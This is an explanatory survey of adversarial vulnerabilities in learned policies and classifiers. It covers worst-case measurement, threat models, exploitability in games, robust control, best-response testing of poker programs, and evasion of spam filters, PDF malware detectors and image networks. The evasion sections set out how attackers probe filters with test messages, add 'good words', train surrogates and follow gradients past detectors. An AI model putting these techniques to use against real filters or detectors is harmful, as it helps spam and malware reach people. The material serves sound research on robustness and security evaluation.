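# Adversarial vulnerabilities in learned policies and how they are measured

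## What a learned policy is and how its worst case is defined

A learned policy is a rule, acquired through training rather than written by a programmer, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a program that plays Go, a controller for a robot arm or a language model that operates a computer, and the rule is usually a neural network. Many such policies do very well on average. An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that ordinary use rarely exposes but that someone can find by searching for an input, an opponent or a situation that makes the policy fail badly. The study of these weaknesses takes ideas and much of its vocabulary from control theory, game theory and computer security.

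In a self-driving car on a motorway, the agent is the driving program. Several times a second it receives an observation (camera images, its own speed, the distance to other cars) and chooses an action, such as steering or braking. Its designers assign a number, the reward, to what happens next, such as one point for each second of safe progress and minus a thousand for a collision. One trip from slip road to exit is an episode, and the total reward over the trip is the return. Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase its return. The observation is separate from the road itself, so a dirty lens changes what the policy receives without changing the traffic.

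The usual mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use the version for agents with an imperfect view of the world. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations X, with three functions: T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step; and O(x | s), the probability of observing x in state s. A policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action after observation x, and its expected return is

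J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 the sum is the plain total.

### Average and worst case

J(π) is an average over the randomness in the traffic and any randomness in the policy. It can be estimated by running many episodes and taking the mean. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that no such shortcut exists for the worst case. Its example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

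Let Δ be the set of things an attacker may do, and J(π, δ) the expected return of policy π when the attacker does δ. The worst case is the minimum of J(π, δ) over all δ in Δ. Because J is an expected value, it still averages over chance, and the minimum is taken only over the attacker's choices. A worst-case figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what Δ contains. If the attacker may drop a bridge on the motorway, for example, every driving policy has the same worst case. Training against too large a set also does harm. Schott and colleagues note that it pushes a policy towards giving every action equal probability, whatever the state.

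### What the attacker may touch, know and spend

A threat model describes Δ in words. It specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

In the motorway example, an attacker could tamper with the camera feed. This changes the observation but not the true state of the road, so it does damage only if it changes the policy's decision. An attacker could instead leave the decision correct but corrupt the action before it reaches the wheels, so that a steering angle α becomes α + ε. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) covers this case for an attacker with access to both the agent's action stream and its training environment. An attacker could also change the environment's dynamics, such as the grip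 of the road or the speed of the surrounding vehicles just as the car pulls out. Schott and colleagues observe that changing the dynamics at a single step alters the rest of the trip, because the car is then actually in a different place.

An attacker can instead drive another car. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) emphasises this possibility because other road users affect what a car's camera sees, but only through physically possible behaviour. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

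All of these attacks target a policy that has finished training. Attackers can also interfere during training, by poisoning the data or the rewards, or by planting a backdoor that a later trigger activates. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates training-time attacks from deployment-time attacks. The distinction matters for measurement because poisoning shows what a corrupted training process can produce, whereas an attack on a finished policy shows what uncorrupted training did produce, which is the subject here. The finished policy, called the victim, normally stays fixed while the attacker works. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then stop changing it.

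Attacks are grouped into three categories by how much the attacker knows about the policy. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights (the numbers set by training) and the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these and can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. Grey-box covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would shift the policy's output, and use it to search directly for the most harmful change. A black-box attacker must either estimate these effects through repeated queries or train an imitation of the policy, called a surrogate, and attack that in the hope that the same attack will work on the original.

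"Black-box" is a loose label for attacks on agents, because there is more to know about an agent than about a classifier. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) distinguishes access to the weights, the network structure, the training algorithm and the training environment. In its account of earlier work, one "black-box" attacker lacked only the weights, while another lacked the training algorithm too. The attacker in the 2019 paper also lacks the training environment, and so cannot simply retrain a copy of the victim.

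Few real attackers would have white-box access. The main reason to grant it anyway, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that it tests a system against the worst adversary. A policy that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive one with less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its own workings secret.

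An attacker's knowledge is also separate from its budget. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of queries, computing power and time available as further limits on the attacker. The attackers in Gleave and colleagues' work, for example, could not see the victim's weights but could play against it without limit. Such differences make it risky to compare attack success rates (the share of attempts in which an attacker reaches a stated goal). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, rejects such comparisons outright when the threat models or the attackers' goals differ.

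### Best response and exploitability

Games allow a cleaner definition of the worst case, because the rules already fix what an opponent may do. Suppose two players are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value: the average result that a player can guarantee by playing optimally, whatever the opponent does. Now freeze one player's policy π. From the opponent's side the game has become a one-player problem, since the frozen policy is just another part of the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning method can look for the strategy that does best in it. That strategy is the best response to π. Exploitability is the shortfall it causes:

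exploitability of π = value of the game − result of π against its best response

An optimal policy has an exploitability of zero.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. In this example, the policy plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per round |
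| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the best response. The policy then averages −0.1 per round, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. A tester who tried only rock would measure an average of 0 and miss this weakness, and one who tried only scissors would find that the policy wins on average.

In a population made up mostly of scissors players, this flawed policy wins more than it loses, as the scissors row shows, while the unexploitable policy, which plays each move one third of the time, breaks even against everybody. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent's average result depends on which opponents one assumes, and that rankings mislead where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Exploitability does not depend on the population, but it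 takes no account of how hard the best response is to find. In a game scored only as won or lost, a program that loses to one obscure sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that resigns at once, provided the sequence works every time.

The definition also depends on the game being zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues considered only zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. A driver willing to crash can ruin anyone's trip, and the ruined trip is weak evidence of how well the victim drives.

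### What an attack proves, and what a proof adds

The best response is by definition the most damaging opponent, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the result against any particular opponent. Testing a policy against any opponent therefore gives a lower bound on its vulnerability. The rock-only tester's result of 0 is a valid lower bound on the true value of 0.1, but it is not useful.

To bound vulnerability from above, one has to rule out every opponent, including those nobody has tried. In the example a crude argument goes like this: the policy never plays any move more than 40% of the time, so no opponent can win more than 40% of rounds, and hence none can gain more than 0.4 per round. That is a valid proof of robustness, and a loose one. With the rock test and the crude proof in hand, an analyst knows only that exploitability lies somewhere from 0 to 0.4. A sharper argument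 closes the gap. Any mixture of moves earns a weighted average of the three gains in the table, and no average of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 exceeds 0.1. The paper player shows that 0.1 is attainable, so the bounds meet. (Writers who speak of robustness instead of vulnerability turn the words round: for Carlini and colleagues an attack gives an upper bound on robustness.)

For policies of practical interest, the lower and upper bounds on the worst case seldom meet. Researchers have computed exact exploitability for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but the computation is infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Timbers and colleagues therefore train an approximate best response and treat its winnings as a lower bound. Such a bound can fall well short of the true value. Against a poker policy that acts at random, an older search method found losses of 5,690 thousandths of a big blind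 (the larger forced bet) per hand and the newer method found 7,960, while the true figure, again summed over both seats, was 8,800. Proofs are also limited. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues described verifying even modestly sized neural networks as often computationally intractable, and the guarantees then available mostly covered only a specific list of inputs.

In ordinary testing, the average loss on fresh data is an unbiased estimate of the true average, but a score against one chosen attacker is biased and always makes the model look safer than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's obscurity to that attacker. The gap can be large, as with one image-recognition defence that scored 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under a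 stronger attack.

A lower bound also requires enough data. After 100 rounds of paper against the 40-30-30 policy, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.08, almost as large as the gain itself. A tester who tries many attackers and reports only the highest gain can overstate the damage, because that gain may be partly luck. The tester should run the best attacker again on new rounds before reporting its result.

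### Two questions about these failures

Attacks give only lower bounds on how badly an agent can fail, so searching for failures may not be a sound way to assess it. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an attack can fail because the policy is strong or because the attacker is weak, and the two can't be distinguished from the score alone. Developers also train on the failures they find, which has different requirements from assessment.

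The other question is whether the weaknesses of trained agents are new or are an old weakness in a new setting. "New" can mean several things, and four tests distinguish these meanings.

Learned policies can fail for different reasons. Image classifiers are also neural networks, and tiny changes to a picture can make them badly wrong. If a driving policy fails because its network misreads a slightly altered camera image, the cause is a defect already known in image classifiers. A policy trained by self-play, against copies of itself, might fail for another reason. Timbers and colleagues note that it has trained on only a particular distribution of play, which an opponent can leave by making legal moves. Whether that counts as a new kind of failure depends on whether older game programs had similar gaps.

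Another test is whether the attacker needs a new kind of access. An attacker needs privileged access to edit the pixels that reach a robot, but not to move their own piece or drive their own car. Spammers don't need it either, since they use only inputs the system accepts from everyone, so attacks made by moving a piece or driving a car should be compared with spam as well as with pixel editing.

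A classifier gives one answer, while a policy acts repeatedly, and its actions affect what it observes next. Errors may compound, or the policy may recover a moment later. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim to change the policy's next decision as much as possible from attacks that aim to lower the return over the whole episode. On the motorway, the first kind might switch the car between two equally good lanes, which does no harm, while the second would hold off until the car neared its exit, where a wrong decision would lower the return. Acting over many steps creates an additional vulnerability if an attack planned over the episode does more damage than a step-by-step attack with the same budget.

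The last test is how well a policy can be repaired. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it, may stop the attacks used in training but leave others open. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation nearly worthless unless the attacker adapts to the defence. The comparison between agents and classifiers therefore has to start after the repair, with a new attacker searching the repaired policy for weaknesses. It should measure how much damage that attacker still does, how much more searching it needs, and how much the repair reduced ordinary performance.

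## Worst-case tests of controllers and poker programs, 1978 to 2017

Decision rules that do very well on average but fail under a small, well-chosen change existed before deep learning. By the 1970s, control engineers used the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method as a standard way to compute the best controller on average. It applies to linear systems with Gaussian noise in both the motion and the sensors. The method minimises the expected value of a quadratic cost, which adds the squared deviation from the target to the squared control effort. In an LQG controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state from the noisy sensor readings, and a regulator multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers to produce the command.

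Such a controller is optimal for its designer's model, but the real machine always differs a little from that model. Engineers measure how much difference a system can tolerate with stability margins. The gain margin, for example, is the factor by which the actuator's real strength can differ from its modelled strength before the system becomes unstable, meaning that deviations grow instead of dying out. Safonov and Athans had recently shown that the regulator alone, if it can measure the full state directly, always has a gain margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of about two. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed once the Kalman filter is in the loop.

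Doyle's proof is a counterexample with only two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, y is the sensor reading, and w and v are noise. The actuator has strength m, which the filter takes to be exactly 1. The optimal controller depends on two numbers: f, which grows as the designer penalises deviations more heavily, and d, which grows with the assumed intensity of w. Both are always greater than 4. Doyle derived two conditions that the system must meet to be stable, and together they confine m to a narrow range:

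1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

With d = f = 10,000, the upper limit on m is 1.00000001, so an actuator that exceeds its specification by more than one part in a hundred million makes the system unstable. Even in the mildest case, as d and f approach 4, m has to stay between 0.875 and 1.0625. An engineer would not discover this by simulating the model, however many times, because m equals 1 in every simulation.

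The result shows that an LQG controller can be fragile, not that every one is, so Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. In his example, heavier penalties on deviation and larger assumed noise shrink the margins, although engineers had often used both as informal ways to make a controller less sensitive. As a remedy, Doyle tentatively suggested designing the filter for noise that the real system does not have, which deliberately gives up some optimality.

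### Dynamics chosen by an adversary

Over the next two decades control theorists developed methods that build the worst case into the design. The best known is H-infinity control, which rests on the observation that a modelling error has the same effect as an outside disturbance. If a joint has more friction than the model assumes, it moves as though someone were pushing against it. The designer therefore imagines an opponent who chooses the disturbance w while the controller chooses the command u. With z for the deviation that the controller should keep small, the two sides play a zero-sum game over the total

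∫ (z² − g²w²) dt

which the controller minimises and the opponent maximises. The term g²w² charges the opponent for force, so that brute strength alone does not win. If the controller can hold the total at or below zero, the deviation never exceeds g times the disturbance in overall size. A result called the small-gain theorem then guarantees stability against every modelling error that amplifies signals by less than 1/g. One calculation covers all such errors, including those that nobody has thought to simulate.

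Robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea to problems with a list of distinct states and actions. An ordinary Markov decision process takes the transition probabilities as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from data, and the optimal policy can be very sensitive to the estimation errors. The robust version replaces each probability distribution with a set of plausible ones, P(s, a), such as a statistical confidence region. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, describes the problem as a contest in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, having observed it, picks the probabilities that give the lowest expected return. The best guaranteed value of a state s is then

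V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum is the policy's choice of action and the minimum is the adversary's choice of dynamics. To measure a policy that already exists, one drops the maximum and inserts the action that the policy takes. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave both versions in 2003. They also identified uncertainty sets for which the robust calculation costs hardly more than the ordinary one.

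The equation holds only if the adversary's choice of probabilities in one state does not limit its choice in another. Iyengar calls this property rectangularity and concedes that it is not always appropriate. Suppose a car has to cross two bridges, with a 1% chance of skidding on a dry bridge and a 10% chance on a stormy one, and a storm is certain to hit exactly one of them. The chance of at least one skid is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. Under rectangularity, the adversary can send the storm to both bridges, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%.

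The 19% is a valid but loose upper bound on the danger, and a designer who relied on it might take a long, unnecessary detour. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that rectangular sets can lead to highly conservative policies, while solving the problem with fully general sets is intractable. As a compromise, they propose a model in which a few common factors drive the transition probabilities in many states. Researchers are still working on sets between these two extremes, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a book-length introduction, covers one called "lightning does not strike twice".

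### Adversaries as training partners

The exact calculation needs a manageable list of states, and a walking robot has no such list because its joint angles vary continuously. In 2000, Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* replaced the calculation with learning. Their system trains three parts: a critic that estimates the future return, an actor that adjusts the control to raise it, and a disturber that adjusts an outside force to lower it. As in H-infinity control, the disturber's objective includes a penalty for the force it uses.

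Morimoto and Doya first tried the method on a linearised pendulum, where the actor and disturber came close to the exact solution given by H-infinity theory. They then trained a controller to swing up a full, nonlinear pendulum weighing 1 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The controller still succeeded with a 3 kg pendulum and a friction coefficient of 0.3, whereas one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed. On the original pendulum, however, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings than the robust one.

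In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended this approach to neural-network policies for five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A second network, the adversary, pushes on chosen points of the body, such as the feet, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. The policy learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against the fixed policy, and the cycle repeats.

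The stated aim was to improve the policy's conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is its average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Random sampling finds those cases slowly, whereas an adversary trained to hinder the policy produces them directly. Setting the adversary's maximum force replaces choosing the fraction, because a stronger adversary produces rarer and worse cases. If the force is too great, the task becomes impossible and the policy learns nothing.

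Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. On the four harder tasks, adversarial training gave a higher mean return even when nothing disturbed the policies at test time. The best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best one trained without the adversary. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the corresponding scores were 5,444 and 5,093. The best adversarially trained hopper and swimming robot did very slightly worse than those trained without the adversary. When the researchers changed the mass or friction of the simulated bodies, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their performance.

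Pinto and colleagues also froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it, in effect searching for a best response. The adversarially trained policies performed better in this test, and Pinto and colleagues attribute this to the policies having trained against similar adversaries. The result may therefore not extend to other types of push, since a policy can learn to resist one type and stay vulnerable to others. The tests with altered mass and friction are better evidence of general robustness, although the researchers did not choose those alterations to do the most damage.

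A later comparison was less favourable. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* pitted several controllers against worst-case disturbances within fixed bounds.

In this 2020 paper, controllers with a mathematically enforced stability guarantee stayed stable throughout, while policies trained by the method of Pinto and colleagues either became unstable or had much larger losses. Training against an adversary had improved these policies but put no limit on how badly they could fail.

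### Exact best responses in limit poker

Poker researchers used an adversary to measure a policy without changing it. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. In the limit form of the game, the rules fix the size of every bet.

A best-response calculation works backwards from the end of the game. For each way a hand can finish, the program weights the payoff by the probability that the opponent's policy would have led there. It then keeps the action with the highest value at each of its own earlier decisions. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and visiting each once would take about ten years at three billion states a second.

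Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced the computation to 76 processor-days without any approximation. Their program steps through the public cards and actions and handles all 1,326 possible private hands together at each point, which they estimate made it about 110 times faster. At the end of each game, it sorts the private hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair. It also treats situations that differ only in interchangeable suits as one, which makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors can finish in just over a day.

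Tournament results had revealed little about a program's exploitability, which is how much it would lose to a best response. Poker researchers measure winnings in milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, had beaten a program called Hyperborean by only 3 milliblinds, with a margin of error of 2. Against a best response, Rockhopper would lose 300 and Hyperborean 135. PULPO, which won the event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field, would lose 399. Exploitability across the seven programs tested ranged from 135 to 422, while a strong human professional aims to win at least 50.

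These are exact worst cases, but they assume an opponent who knows the policy completely. Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary without that knowledge would be unlikely to win even the 135.

The way designers built the programs explains much of the weakness. The full game was too large to solve, so they solved a smaller, abstract game that grouped similar hands, then used that solution in the real game. They often used counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that goes through the abstract game many times and shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. As the algorithm ran, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting.

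Finer abstractions consistently reduced exploitability in these experiments, and researchers could now check whether a change had helped. In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, using more than 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage.

### Local best response, step by step

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of chips, and the competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a substitute called local best response, which plays ordinary hands of poker against the policy and makes each decision with a short calculation.

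The tester first gives equal probability to every private hand the opponent could hold, except those containing one of the tester's own cards. After each action by the opponent, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hand's probability by the probability that the policy would take that action with that hand, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose only two hands are possible, and the policy raises 90% of the time with the strong one and 30% of the time with the weak one. If the hands were equally likely before a raise, the strong hand has a probability of 75% after it.

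When its own turn comes, the tester looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. It deals out every possible set of remaining public cards and computes w, its chance of winning against the opponent's likely hands. Folding counts as zero. If calling costs c chips, its estimated value is

w·pot − (1 − w)·c

For a bet of b chips the tester also computes F, the probability that the policy will fold in reply, and w′, its own chance of winning against the hands that would stay in. The estimated value of the bet is

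F·pot + (1 − F)·[w′·(pot + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)]

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, and the tester has nothing to call and a 55% chance of winning. Checking, or passing without a bet, is worth 5.5 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold 40% of the time, and the tester would beat the remaining hands 45% of the time, the bet is worth 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 5.5), or 6.1 chips. The tester therefore bets, because it chooses the action with the highest estimated value. It folds if no estimate is above zero.

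The assumption about later betting is usually false, but it cannot make the policy look worse than it is. The tester uses the assumption only to choose among legal actions, and the reported score is the average number of chips the tester wins in complete hands. No legal strategy can win more on average than the best response, so a bad assumption can only lower the score. Luck can still raise the score in a finite sample, so Lisý and Bowling report confidence intervals.

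The tester must know how likely the policy is to take each action with every hand it might hold, which an opponent at a real table could not find out by asking. The tester does not need to know how the policy computes these probabilities.

### One policy, three scores

Lisý and Bowling first tried the tester on a policy so simple that they could work out its exploitability by hand. This policy always calls, whatever its cards. The best response is to wait until all the public cards are out and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and the bet wins three quarters of the time. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is

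½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

A tester that may only fold or call scores 0, because it never has a reason to fold and both players call to the end. If it may also bet the size of the pot or all its chips in any round, it scores 34.0. It scores 49.0 if it must call in the first two rounds and may bet only in the last two. Being free to bet in any round lowers its score because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and a hand that is only narrowly ahead often loses once later cards are dealt. All three scores are correct lower bounds for the same policy.

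Lisý and Bowling then tested four programs from the annual competition. Two were older Hyperborean programs, and the others were Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They could not test that year's winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its developers were unable to support the evaluation before the paper's deadline. The top three programs of 2016 were almost level, with every match between them decided by less than 24 milliblinds per hand. The researchers also tested a program that distinguishes every possible hand but considers only a few bet sizes. The table gives the tester's winnings in milliblinds per hand.

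| Program | Tester only folds or calls | Tester chooses among 56 bets in all rounds | Tester chooses among 56 bets in last two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| No grouping of hands | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

The four competition programs all group similar hands together, and each lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to the most successful version of the tester. A program that folded every hand would lose one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other. Its average loss of 0.75 per hand, even against a worst-case opponent, is less than a quarter of what each of the four lost. Differences of one or two hundredths of a big blind had decided the competition, and they were almost no guide to weaknesses this large.

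The tester won less against both Hyperborean programs with 56 bets available from the start than with no bets, because it bet too early and drove opponents out before they had put much money in the pot. The best version won about eight times as much. The ranking of the programs is uncertain. Act1 had the lowest score of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Its low score may mean only that this tester was poorly suited to it.

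The tester can greatly underestimate a policy's weakness, as it did with the program that did not group hands. When restricted to the bet sizes that the program considered, the tester lost 536 milliblinds per hand, even though a full best response under the same restriction would win 90. When it could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 milliblinds per hand. The program had computed replies to only a few bet sizes and had to treat any other bet as one of those.

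The poker programs had near-optimal strategies for a simplified game and lost heavily in the real one. Similarly, the controller in Doyle's example was optimal for an actuator of strength 1 and became unstable at other strengths. However, any poker player can legally make an unusual bet, whereas an adversary normally can't change an actuator's strength.

Lisý and Bowling concluded that no-limit poker needed a substantially different approach. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes one such approach, DeepStack, which was published soon afterwards, in 2017. DeepStack computes its strategy during play, using neural networks to estimate the value of later positions, instead of relying on a simplified game solved in advance. It was the first program to beat professional players at no-limit hold'em. Local best response depends on poker knowledge that its designers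 wrote in by hand, which Timbers and colleagues later replaced with a trained opponent.

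## Evasion of classifiers, from spam filters to image networks, since 2004

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. Unlike poker programs, for which researchers had to build worst-case opponents, spam filters faced real ones, and by the early 2000s spammers were rewording their messages to get past them. Security researchers call this evasion, an attack that changes only the input and not the trained classifier.

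Most filters of the time used naive Bayes, which learns a weight for each word:

weight = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail)]

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can keep the sales pitch and still lower the total by adding words with negative weights, which are more common in legitimate mail than in spam.

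*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows all of the filter's weights. In the simplest version, the spammer may add up to 20 words to a message, starting with those the filter treats as the strongest signs of legitimate mail. In a test on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list, the filter missed 94 of the original messages and all 481 altered ones.

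Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the filter's best response. For each incoming message, the new filter considers which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence for blocking it. It missed only 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail. However, the spammer in this test was still attacking the old filter. When the researchers let the spammer learn a new model of the filter in every round, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked legitimate again.

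### Spammers who can only send test messages

A real spammer doesn't know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much this matters. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

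Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because spammers had already used so many of them that an average dictionary word made a message look more like spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts that John Graham-Cumming had found the same in 2004. Adding words that are common in news articles or newsgroup posts but rare in spam, chosen by comparing public collections of text, worked much better.

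A spammer with an account behind the filter can do even better by sending test messages. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes the accepted one into the blocked one a word at a time until a single word flips the decision. The filter only just blocks the resulting message. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight. With more test messages, the spammer can find out which of these words are strongest. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

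| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares public word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Takes the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Finds the strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was much easier to defeat than the naive Bayes filter for a spammer who could test it. It relied more heavily on a few words, and its most negative weight was almost five times as large as the naive Bayes filter's.

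In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer facing any linear classifier with yes-or-no features can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages required grows only polynomially with the number of features. The search begins with an accepted message and keeps removing changes, or replacing two changes with one, until neither is possible. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message accepted than some pair in the current disguise, so the search would not have stopped. In trials on the Hotmail filters, the disguises typically used 10% to 17% more changes than the minimum, and never more than 50% more.

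Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. This was essentially what is now called adversarial training. The experiment did not include a spammer who searched the retrained filters for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed and hoped that filters could retrain faster than spammers could search.

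### Gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers

Both of these filters are linear, so each word shifts the score by a fixed amount whatever else the message contains. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013. The detector was a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The strongest attack its designers could devise succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They credited the nonlinearity, but the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

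Earlier evasion methods, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), covered linear classifiers and some others with simply shaped boundaries, but not neural networks or most nonlinear SVMs. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, offered a more general method. It needs only a classifier whose score g(x) changes smoothly with the input x, with high scores meaning malicious. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for

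the x that minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the attacker's budget. The attacker computes the gradient of g, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and repeats. If a step exceeds the budget, the attacker moves x back to the nearest permitted point, an operation called projection.

"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) tested evasion on detectors that count about 100 keywords in a PDF's internal structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because adding them is easy but removing them can break the file. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear SVM missed almost every malicious file. An attacker who didn't know the detector, but had trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by it, did only slightly worse.

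Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat in many places, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost immediately. Biggio and colleagues added a second term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files, which gives the search a direction even where the score is flat. With this term the attack was much more successful. The flat scores had hindered the search without making the networks hard to fool, and researchers confused these two properties again in 2018.

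### Deep image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the same phenomenon from a different direction. They wanted to understand what deep image-recognition networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label:

the r that minimises the size of r, subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

with every pixel of x + r still a valid brightness. They expected to see recognisable changes to the object or its background. Instead the changes were so small that people could hardly see them. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples.

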